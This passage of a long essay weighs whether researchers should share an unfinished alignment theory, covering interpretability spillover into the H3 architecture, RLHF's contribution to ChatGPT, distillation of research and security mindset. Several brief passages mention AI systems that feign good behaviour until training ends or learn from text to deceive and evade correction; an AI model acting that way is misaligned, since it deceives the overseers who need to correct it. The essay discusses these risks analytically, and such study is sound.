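If C is 100 and r is 0.3, the world would have 30 units of alignment work without the paper. A paper that contributes 2 units to alignment and 4 to capabilities (a = 2, c = 4) raises the total to 2 + 0.3 × 96 = 30.8, even though it contributes twice as much to capabilities. A paper that contributes 1 unit to alignment and 5 to capabilities (a = 1, c = 5) lowers the total to 1 + 0.3 × 95 = 29.5.

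The better paper's extra 0.8 units change the outcome only if A, the number of units the world needs, is between 30 and 30.8. If A is 25, the world had enough without them, and if A is 60, it still falls far short.

Another commenter preferred a stricter test, in which a paper must solve a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capabilities problem, so that a/A > c/C. If A is 60, the better paper fails because it supplies 3.3% of the alignment work the world needs and 4% of the capabilities work. If all research had the same ratio as this paper, the world would have 50 units of alignment work when AI arrived, 10 fewer than it needs. The paper does improve on the average ratio, but that is a low standard because the average is very bad.

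The model may mislead because it treats insights as interchangeable quantities that add up. The incomplete argument in the four researchers' notebook may be worth nothing until somebody fills the gap and a great deal afterwards, so no single value of a would be sensible. The worry about the last 5% is the same problem on the capabilities side. The model also leaves out time. If the world does five units of capability work a year, a paper with c = 4 brings AI forward by almost ten months, and governments lose those months too. As the commenter who proposed the model pointed out, someone pessimistic enough to rely on a rescue from outside the field should want to delay all research for as long as possible.

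Using the model also requires estimating a and c, which MIRI assumed nobody can do in advance. Past cases at least give some idea of how large a and c have been.

### What Hungry Hungry Hippos took from interpretability

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Many alignment researchers value it because it might let people check what a system is doing instead of trusting its answers. The best-known example of its spillover into AI development is Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model architecture.

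Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. Attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a running summary, x, and updates it as each token u arrives:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ, and the output is yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ.

A state space model learns the matrices A, B, C and D during training. The computation it needs grows only a little faster than the length of the text, but until 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

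Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had meanwhile studied how transformers pick up patterns from their input text, and found components they called induction heads. When a token has occurred before, an induction head finds what came after it last time and predicts the same again. If "Michael Faraday" has appeared once in the text, a model with induction heads will predict "Faraday" the next time "Michael" appears. The researchers argued that this ability and its variants explain most of what transformers learn from context.

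In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding to work out what state space models lacked. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model had to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". The two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on induction and imperfectly on associative recall. The table also gives the perplexity of larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

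| Model | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 solves the recall task by joining two state space layers with multiplications. The first layer remembers the previous token. When "2" arrives just after "a", a multiplication lets "2" through into the memory of the second layer, and it blocks "4", which follows "c". The second layer holds "2" until the end of the sequence. When "a" appears again, another multiplication lets the stored "2" out. In symbols the layer computes

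Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, SSM_shift is the short memory and SSM_diag the long one.

Interpretability helped Fu and colleagues, but only in part. They took the induction task from the Anthropic work, and interpretability gave them a good idea of which failure to repair. But associative recall came from a 2016 paper on another kind of network, and the multiplications came from linear attention, an older version of attention that uses less compute.

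The repair cut the perplexity of a pure state space model from 24.0 to 21.0, nearly closing the gap with the transformer. The best-known results came from hybrids, which kept two attention layers. The H3 hybrid reached 19.6 and beat the transformer, but Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task badly, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. So once a model had a little attention, the design inspired by interpretability lowered perplexity by only about 0.2 points. At 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large mixed collection of text, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer, but that speed comes from the running summary, which every state space model has.

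*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of this family of models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap in language modeling. It also traces later software for running such models efficiently to H3's FlashConv, which was an engineering advance not based on induction heads. H3 still applied the same fixed update to every token, and later designs such as Mamba made the update depend on the token. Interest in recall continued with *Zoology* (2023), which measures and improves recall in efficient language models and cites both H3 and the induction-heads work.

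*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, also mentions Hyena, a successor whose authors thanked researchers working on the mechanistic understanding of transformers for inspiration. The post's author did not expect either architecture to become the state of the art or to advance AI much, but began to take the risk of publishing interpretability work more seriously. That seems about right, though Fu and colleagues drew on a finished and widely read paper, so the case is weaker evidence about sharing notebooks.

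### Criteria for publishing interpretability work

H3 was one reason two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, set out criteria in 2023 for publishing work of this kind. They thought no general answer was possible, and that the decision should depend mainly on how easily a piece of work advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They recommended sharing work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and starting with a small number of trusted people and organisations if it has a lot. They added that "publishing" covers everything from a document shared among colleagues to a popular Twitter thread, and that authors can't always predict which posts will spread.

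They also warned that a few decisions will account for most of the harm or benefit, so a run of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one is safe. If one paper in fifty is dangerous, a researcher still has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of publishing five harmless ones in a row.

Hobbhahn and Chan also thought it likely that the better an interpretability tool is for alignment, the more it will help capabilities, which makes the criteria harder to apply. If the benefit to capabilities always rises in proportion to the benefit to alignment, every paper has the same ratio, and we can't use the ratio to decide which papers to hold back. The ratio is useful only for comparing research on topics that differ in how much they help each side. Accordingly, a reader of the case study on H3 advised interpretability researchers to study what models value and how to influence it, and to avoid general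 accounts of how transformers work. Another reader objected that narrow work solves only the problems that people already know about.

Several people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish. If a result would be too dangerous to release, it would usually have been better to work on something else. That is sensible advice for a researcher with many possible projects, but it comes too late for the four with the notebook.

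### Has interpretability improved AI systems much?

Chan himself doubted that it had. In discussing the case study, he said he knew of no capability advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human understanding. Chan still didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. Few advances of any kind last, so each case is weak evidence, and a single one that did last could matter a great deal.

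Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, disagreed in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He said that one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability. His examples include a 2013 image classifier whose designers used a new method of seeing what the network responded to, better vision models after the discovery of "register tokens", and the state space models that followed research on induction heads. He also included research on how transformers represent a word's position, which helped models handle much longer texts.

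Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an advance. Chan wanted advances that survived in the strongest models, while Potts counted any improvement that careful analysis had helped to produce, even informal analysis by people who would not call themselves interpretability researchers. H3 is a success by Potts's standard but a failure, or at best doubtful, by Chan's. Potts was also defending his field against the charge of uselessness, which gave him a reason to count generously.

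Potts was less generous about safety, and thought that interpretability had not really come close to making AI safer. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody caught it beforehand by analysing the network's internals. So even if interpretability has produced few capability gains, that doesn't show that publishing is worth the risk, because the alignment gains have been small too.

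One commenter on the case study argued that the balance will get worse, because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and far more people work on them. A reply pointed out that one more way to improve capabilities may add very little if many already exist, whereas a single workable alignment method could be extremely valuable if hardly any exist. An insight that is technically as useful for capabilities as for alignment might therefore do much more for alignment. We can't tell whether it would from the number of people working on each or from the record so far.

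### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A larger possible spillover came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers helped to develop. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score so that differences in score predict the choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

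1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

so an answer with a lead of one point should win 73% of the time. Further training then adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who led much of the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI and DeepMind, saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't check for themselves. But RLHF also makes a model much more pleasant to use. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay whose author worked at both companies, traces how RLHF went from experiments in toy environments to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model, and then to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

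In a passage the essay quotes, Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT's effect, which he thought would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. The essay's main evidence against him is OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The essay takes the larger model to have already learned from demonstrations. If it had not, the comparison would show only that some training on instructions helps. The essay also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected reinforcement learning to be too easy an approach to work and later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

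This is decent evidence that RLHF made chatbots better. It is weaker evidence about how the public would have received a chatbot without RLHF, because people rating pairs of answers notice differences that a first-time user might miss.

Christiano's other defence would hold even if RLHF did speed up AI development. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. Progress that is possible but hasn't happened yet is usually called an "overhang". If society adapts better to gradual change, using up the overhang early is good for safety.

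The essay replies that early progress normally lets other people do more later. The argument from overhangs works only if something else, such as the supply of computer chips, holds progress back in the meantime. But excitement about AI also brings money for chips, and the essay cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Each defender of early progress assumed that some other bottleneck would remain, while colleagues were finding safety reasons to remove it. The reply shows that Christiano's argument depends on a bottleneck, which he has to identify. It doesn't refute him, since nobody can observe the world without RLHF.

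The remaining defence is that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, which is plausible as a claim about the technique. But according to the essay, the people most likely to have done so, at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, were often other researchers who professed concern for safety and reasoned the same way. When everyone in a small group discounts their own contribution because the others would make it, the discounted contributions can add up to almost nothing even though the group's actual effect is large. In the ratio model, this amounts to setting c too low for every paper.

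The essay argues that people who set out to advance alignment relative to capabilities did something close to the opposite, and should be trusted less when they use such arguments again. Its author does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Some of the evidence is personal recollection, and the author admits to having made similar excuses while at OpenAI.

RLHF was a working method with impressive demonstrations from well-known companies, so it met none of Wentworth's conditions for obscurity. Keeping the papers private would also have made little difference, because the researchers' own employers built the products. Knowledge also spread when researchers changed jobs. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which the essay quotes, Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind knowing that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size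 of its last public one. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them to hurry. They did, and DeepMind's first large language model came out of work he began in 2020.

### When the reader is an AI system

Wentworth's model depends on readers being short of time, but an AI system can read everything. One commenter on his post raised this point about training data, the text from which language models learn. The commenter thought that including alignment research was usually good, since it might make future systems better at alignment research relative to capabilities research, but that it could also teach them to deceive people.

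Another participant thought this would have very little effect, because a system able to take over the world could work out the ideas for itself, and a little text would not change its motives. That may be true of such a system, but a less able one could still learn something from the text that it would not have thought of. A further reply described a related danger, that a system clever enough to reflect on its values but not to foresee every mistake might settle on the wrong values. The four researchers might reasonably worry more about a passage on how a system could evade correction than about the rest of their definitions.

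AI systems can now also look up published work and act on it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), published through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a team of AI agents built to do a limited kind of alignment research. For each of ten failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then proposed training methods, wrote a short paper on each, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and compared scores. They continued until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours.

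For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

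In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave fresh teams of agents a human idea and told them to implement it faithfully, filling in any details it left out. Wentworth had assumed that getting from theory to practice takes months, but these agents tried it within hours. However, the thirty runs that started from a human idea did only about as well as the thirty in which agents chose their own direction. A developer with such agents might therefore gain little from one more partial idea. But both sets of agents had read the same published literature, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without other people's ideas.

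Extending these results to an unfinished theory requires a fairly long inference. Chen and colleagues chose the failures the agents worked on partly because existing tests can score them, and there is no test for whether a definition of "optimization" is the right one. Still, if agents can quickly try out any part of a theory that produces a number, a partial idea may become useful to its readers sooner than it would have in 2022. Readers who want more capable systems can use agents as easily as those who want safer ones. *What just happened?* makes a similar point about the agents themselves: a system that is good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research.

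Chen and colleagues checked their methods for effects on capabilities and rejected any that left the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method that made the model better at those things would have passed. If the inference holds, the four researchers should look most carefully at anything in their notebook that an engineer could already turn into a training method and a score. Their incomplete argument about correction is probably safer to show this sort of reader, because an agent could not quickly tell whether it had filled the gap.

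## Waiting until the theory can be explained clearly

Even if the notebook would not help anyone build more powerful systems, the four researchers might do better to wait until they can explain it. Soares was not keen to push MIRI's work on anyone until it was significantly more distilled, but he did not say how to tell when a theory has reached that point.

### What distillation is

Distilling research means reworking it until it is short, clear and usable by people who did not produce it. *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a topic page on LessWrong, defines it more broadly, as making a complex subject easier to understand. That would also include a good simplification, which usually leaves things out. A newspaper article can help readers understand that magnets and electric currents affect each other, but nobody could design a motor from it. An engineer who has learned Maxwell's equations can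 use them, though they are much harder to learn.

Peer review has a different purpose from distillation. Reviewers check whether a paper's claims are right and worth publishing, so they can approve a correct proof that hardly anyone can follow. A distiller may find mistakes too, because a step that doesn't work is hard to explain.

Machine learning engineers also use "distillation" to mean training one network to imitate another. A large network might classify a photograph as "cat 70%, fox 25%, dog 5%", and a smaller one learns to produce the same percentages. The small network ends up behaving much like the large one, without anyone needing to understand either one better.

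### Why it is work in its own right

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares learning a field to climbing a mountain that every generation makes taller. Olah and Carter see the climb as a debt because earlier researchers could have built paths and didn't, though people tend to see it as a mark of progress. Programmers similarly speak of technical debt when they write code in a hurry and leave problems to fix later. Research debt includes poor explanations, bad notation, ideas that nobody has properly digested, and ideas that a few people have digested without publishing the better version.

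Their case for explaining ideas clearly depends on the number of readers, because an author explains an idea once but every reader has to understand it. Suppose rough notes take two hours to write and five to understand, while a clear account takes 20 hours to write and one to understand. With n readers, the rough notes take 2 + 5n hours in total and the clear account takes 20 + n. For one reader that is 7 hours against 21, so the author should send the notes. With five readers the clear account takes slightly less time, 25 hours against 27, and with a hundred it takes 120 against 502.

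This helps explain why MIRI allowed an exception for a suitable project that approaches it. A theory needs a clear write-up if thousands of strangers are going to read it, but a single project can send three engineers to spend a day at the whiteboard. The four researchers therefore can't reasonably refuse the company on the ground that explaining the notebook would take too long.

Olah and Carter also argue that distillation is more than polish, because explaining an idea well often means changing it. This can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so they thought a field could not leave the job to one textbook writer or to less skilled people. Few researchers were doing it in 2017. Olah and Carter blamed a lack of support, since distillers had no career path and colleagues did not count the work as a real contribution.

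Wentworth made a similar complaint about alignment in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He had spent about two months turning one piece of rough mathematics into a post, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He suggested two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller takes published work and finds new examples, the intuition behind the mathematics and the reasons it matters. An adjunct distiller joins a researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking. Because Faraday published, Maxwell could explain his work without being recruited. Only an adjunct can distill a secret theory, so a group that withholds its notes has to find its own distiller.

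Distillation contests and training exercises became popular around this time. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought some of the results were great but many were disappointing, because people were often distilling a subject to learn it and were not yet good at it. Wentworth, commenting on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, agreed that his call had not addressed the main obstacle.

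### How *Embedded Agency* became readable

The usual theory of rational choice treats an agent as something outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and is made of parts that can be changed or work against each other. *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explains the problems that follow. It offers a theory of what people don't understand rather than a solution, but its history is unusually easy to trace.

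Many of the ideas in *Embedded Agency* first appeared in scattered notes. MIRI's bibliography for it includes forum posts on decision theory from 2009, a 2013 draft on tiling agents and several technical reports from 2015. MIRI had also published a research agenda in 2014 that presented problems of this kind as ones people needed to understand to align AI.

In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant turned this material into a series of hand-drawn pages and a longer text. They kept mostly the same problems but framed them differently. A commenter on the opening part, *Embedded Agents*, evidently Garrabrant, wrote that the earlier work had looked like a list of separate things that would be good to know about aligning AI. The new version presented them as parts of one mystery about how an agent inside the world can reason and act at all. The closing part, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), returns to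 puzzles about an imaginary agent called Emmy, such as how she models a world that includes herself. One reader said the series was the first thing that made them feel they understood MIRI's research, and another called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda then available.

A paper followed in February 2019, and in August 2020 Demski substantially revised every version. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* quotes him saying that the old text had often "gestured at an idea" without really explaining it. One passage he rewrote concerns the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent knows its own program, so it might prove in advance that it will take the five. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. "If I take the ten, I will get nothing" would therefore count as true, and an agent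 that relied on it would take the five.

The 2018 text suggested that an agent might know its own action because it was planning ahead or reasoning about other players. A reader could reply that the designers should stop it from doing so. The revision points out that a sufficiently smart agent with access to its own program can always work out how it would behave in given conditions, which makes the problem much harder to avoid.

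The revision also made the text longer. Several people who discussed Wentworth's post disliked the word "distillation" because a chemist distills something to concentrate it, while a good explanation often needs more examples, more pictures and a second attempt at the hard part. One said he could often give the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers then had to fill in too many steps themselves. So "short" is the least important part of the definition. A better test is whether a newcomer can apply the theory to a case its authors did not mention, and say where it stops working.

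### The case for waiting

Readers of an early draft often can't tell why its authors wrote it. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this was part of MIRI's trouble, since mostly the same problems made more sense to some readers once a common theme connected them. A reader who misunderstands the motive may misuse the work. Suppose the notebook contains a definition of "accepts correction" that the four researchers wrote down to find its flaws. An engineer with a deadline may mistake it for a specification and build a system that satisfies it.

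MIRI also drew on its own past to argue for waiting. In 1998, it said, people who took the risks of advanced AI seriously still sometimes talked nonsense about them. Campaigning would have done them little good, because serious scientists notice when someone's concepts are incoherent. Concern about these risks began to spread among machine learning researchers only after its main proponents had cleared up their own confusion. Other things also changed in those years, including AI itself, so clearer arguments don't fully explain the spread.

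Researchers with an unfinished theory also can't say what it is good for, and being able to explain it clearly doesn't always change that. One reader of *Embedded Agents* asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency covers and what the other large pieces are. The reply, evidently from Garrabrant again, was "That is what I am trying to figure out." He compared the work to science, and most other alignment research to engineering. His group was trying to build up understanding until the problem looked easier, while others made plans and fixed the flaws in them. If the four researchers work the same way, they may be able to explain every definition in the notebook before they can tell the company what to do with any of them.

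### Mistaking part of a solution for the whole

The worst result of sharing too early is probably that a recipient mistakes a partial solution for a complete one. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "false sense of security problem". Alignment work persuades people that an AI system is low-risk, so they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Guest and colleagues rank this second among four ways alignment work can backfire, behind speeding up capabilities, though they call the order rough. For unfinished theories it should probably come first, because all of them have something missing and few will do much for AI development.

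Research can create false confidence even if it does not advance capabilities. In a forum debate about when to publish, one participant imagined a method that engineers could use immediately and that solved a large part of the alignment problem without making AI systems more capable. For example, it might give engineers a training objective that captures exactly what people want, but no protection against a system that only pretends to pursue that objective until training ends. The ratio model counts this work as beneficial, because c is zero. But the model is based on how much alignment work exists, so it does not account for the risk that developers will think they have more than they do and act on that belief.

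A safer system can leave everyone worse off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 by releasing a system and loses 100 if the release ends in disaster. It will release the system if it thinks the risk is below 10%. Society gains 20 from the release and loses 1,000 in a disaster, so it should want the release only if the risk is below 2%. At first the risk is 20%, and the company holds back. A new theory then cuts the risk to 15%, but the company thinks the theory is complete and puts the risk at 1%. It releases the system, and society can expect to lose 130 (20 − 0.15 × 1,000) instead of nothing.

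If someone had told the company the true figure, it would have held back. But suppose the theory cuts the risk to 5%. The company will now release the system even if it knows the true figure, and society can expect to lose 30. Guest and colleagues call this a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Explaining the theory more clearly won't help here, because the company already understands the risk. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing instead, so that a regulator can block the release.

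Both examples assume that the company would have held back without the theory. If it was going to release the system at a risk of 20% anyway, cutting the risk to 15% is worth 50 to society. Another participant in the forum debate thought this was usually the case, because leading developers would press ahead whether or not they had a solution. Researchers could also publish a method's flaws along with the method. And a group that withholds every partial solution has to find the complete one by itself, without critics. The first participant accepted much of this, but doubted that stating a flaw would help when the recipient doesn't believe in the problem that the method leaves unsolved. For example, a developer who thinks that AI systems will never feign good behaviour won't worry that a method fails to prevent it.

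The company that wants the notebook is going to build something this year, so on this point sharing looks better than waiting. The remaining danger is that its engineers could drop a precaution, such as testing whether the system can be shut down, because they think the argument about correction has made it unnecessary. The four researchers should ask what the company would do differently with the notebook and list the precautions that the notebook does not replace.

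Waiting for a clear account may even make false confidence worse, because readers are less likely to suspect gaps in a well-illustrated explanation than in a notebook full of crossings-out. *Embedded Agency* is an example. When someone picks the highest-scoring of many options, the score is usually too high, because luck helped that option win. A Bayesian estimate corrects for this. If real quality and luck vary by the same amount and the average option is worth zero, an option that scores 10 is worth about 5 on average. The 2018 text treated such estimates as "the end of the story" for this problem. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, the 2020 revision dropped that claim and added two difficulties: the calculation may be too hard to carry out, and it assumes that the truth is among the possibilities being considered. The revision also corrected the formula, in which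 two terms had been swapped. Anyone who learned the subject only from the much-admired first version would have thought a partial solution was complete.

### Can the condition be met?

Waiting for clarity may be circular, because researchers often need outside readers to make a theory clear. After two years with an idea, researchers can no longer tell which parts are obscure. In his comment on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, Wentworth suggested that the main trap in identifying good explainers is the illusion of transparency, which makes people overestimate how clear something is. Readers often supply good examples, but only once they have something to read. *Embedded Agency* drew on nine years of posts, drafts and reports, most of them public and some by people outside MIRI. If all those writers had waited until they could explain the whole subject, Demski and Garrabrant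 would have had much less to work with.

However, a distiller needs only a few readers, not the public. One suggestion under Wentworth's post was to sit beside someone from the intended audience while they read a draft, ask them to think aloud and watch where they get stuck. Each reader can come to the theory fresh only once, so a group will need new readers for later drafts. Testing drafts this way answers the charge of circularity, but a group that shows its theory to nobody will have trouble ever being able to explain it clearly.

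The second difficulty is that a clear account also helps capabilities researchers. If MIRI's worry about capabilities is right, a theory becomes dangerous to share at about the same time as it becomes ready to share. But researchers can judge the danger much better once they understand their own theory. The pioneers who worried Byrnes would also read rough notes if they had to, so a clear write-up mainly adds readers who are less likely to do anything surprising with it. These replies are fair as long as somebody does judge the danger before sharing. People who have spent a year preparing an explanation for outsiders will want outsiders to read it, and they could easily treat finishing it as permission to share it.

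Some theories may never become simple. MIRI admitted that most of its staff did not expect solutions to the alignment problem to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. Even calculus took more than a century to explain clearly. Leibniz published his version in 1684, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy put the subject on a clear footing in the 1820s, an overhaul that MIRI lists among its historical examples of deconfusion. Mathematicians and astronomers could still make good use of calculus in the meantime, because observations would soon reveal a wrong answer about a planet's orbit. Users of a confused theory of alignment may not discover its errors until the system it was meant to control is already powerful.

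One reply is that a theory doesn't have to fit into three lines. A long account is enough if outsiders can use it. Failure to explain a theory is also informative. Olah and Carter regard it as a common sign that people don't understand an idea as well as they could. If the four researchers have tried for several years and still can't explain their definitions to a capable newcomer, the definitions may be wrong. The researchers could then publish what they tried and where it failed. But unless they set a date for deciding whether to publish, a theory that never becomes clear will stay private.

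### Releasing rough work with a label

Researchers can also release rough work and say that it is rough, as some AI developers already do. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, keeps a blog in addition to its page on the company's website. The company's interpretability researchers post informal updates and ask readers to treat them like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

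From a label of this kind, readers can learn how confident the authors are in the work as a whole, but not which result is the shakiest or what would go wrong if somebody relied on it. To interpret the label, they also need to know how much of what people say at lab meetings turns out to be wrong. Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a piece of alignment work will remain helpful as AI systems become more capable, which would be more useful for avoiding false confidence.

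A new journal for alignment research, announced in 2026, plans a more informative label. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out its policies, says that each accepted paper will carry a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs alongside its own abstract. One of the reviewers will draw on the whole review to describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. The organisers think it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, and estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The review would therefore cost 1.5% to 6% as much as the research, which seems cheap if it stops even a few people from relying on a bad result.

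Authors can't rewrite a reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't agree on it. The most damning abstracts may therefore never appear, though the papers will still be online, because the journal requires every submission to be public already as a preprint. *The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement, said the editors had begun inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They ask for a theorem, a formal framework or at least "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They will reject essays that propose a research agenda without a strong contribution of their own. The four researchers could not publish their notebook there as it stands. But the editors also want more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can state, so there may be a place for the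 notebook if the theory fails.

Evidence that readers heed any of these labels is hard to find. The journal's organisers tried reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, paying one reviewer per paper an extra $100 to write them. *An Alignment Journal* reports that the organisers were very pleased with the abstracts and saw very little of the author-reviewer conflict they had feared. Both findings concern the people who produced the abstracts. To learn about readers, the organisers could give some engineers a paper with its reviewer abstract and others the paper alone, then ask both groups which systems the method would fail on.

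The reviewer who looked back on *Call For Distillers* had read so many weak posts with "distillation" in the title that they had begun to flinch at the word. This is slight evidence that readers can respond to a label, but they may be responding to the average quality of earlier posts that carried it. In that case, a careful note marked "rough" will suffer if most rough notes are bad.

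## What security a recipient needs

A label is little help if readers ignore it or if someone else ends up with the notebook. Soares wanted a suitable recipient to have "an adequate security mindset", which means looking for flaws in one's own plans. This is easy to confuse with having good security, but it is different from operational security, or opsec, the practical measures that stop people from leaking or stealing information. It is also different from research closure, an organisation's ability to keep results within a chosen group instead of releasing them by default. A company can have any one of these without the other two.

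### The habit of looking for failure

The phrase "security mindset" comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) wrote that someone with this mindset thinks about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. His example was a toy ant farm that came without ants but with a card for the buyer to fill in with an address. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named.

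Several engineers objected in the comments that they think about failure all the time. One reader replied that they mostly think about failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security specialists think about an intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* shows why this matters with numbers. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being among them, so even at a billion inputs a second the program will never fail by accident, but an attacker who understands it may still find one. Training an AI system is also a search for a particular outcome, and Yudkowsky adds that any process that searches hard for one can reach states the designers never imagined, even without malice.

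Yudkowsky also distinguishes a security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines that someone will read the file of users' passwords, and so encrypts it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so the key must be on the computer too, and a thief who steals the file may be able to steal the key. A programmer with a security mindset avoids depending on the file's secrecy by storing only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

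The dialogue repeats a real example of an unchecked assumption. Some companies sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained copies of the original messages, with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

The important assumption for the four researchers is that their argument about correction holds. An ordinarily paranoid developer would test its system for each kind of disobedience it could imagine. A developer with a security mindset would also ask what the system could do if the argument were wrong, and keep a separate way to stop it. That developer is much less likely to drop a precaution because the notebook seems to make it unnecessary.

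A developer may find this habit hard to acquire. Schneier suspected that a security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, though he was watching a university course that tried to teach it. Colin Percival disagreed in *Security is Mathematics*, arguing that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions. One of Schneier's readers wasn't fully convinced, because mathematicians usually work within a closed set of rules and attackers don't.

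The researchers can test for the habit with little effort. They could show the company's engineers a rejected definition from their notebook and see whether anyone finds the flaw. They would have to choose the definition carefully, because even a rejected one could give away part of the theory.

### Closure and operational security

The other two notions come from a document that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. MIRI published it in 2022. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed these requirements:

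- **Trustworthy command:** the people with legal and practical control of the project can be trusted with it.
- **Research closure:** the project can keep its code and ideas within a trustworthy group.
- **Strong opsec:** outsiders, including foreign intelligence agencies, can't steal the code or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- **Common-good commitment:** the project's leaders and staff are credibly committed to good outcomes for everyone.
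- **Alignment mindset:** somebody with a deep security mindset and an understanding of how AI systems think can invent new safety measures, and has the authority to impose them. Everyone else expects alignment to be extremely difficult.
- **Resources:** the project has enough computing power, talent and private insights to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

The researcher had also asked for grades of performance. Yudkowsky preferred to sort projects into adequate and inadequate, but he gave several levels for each requirement.

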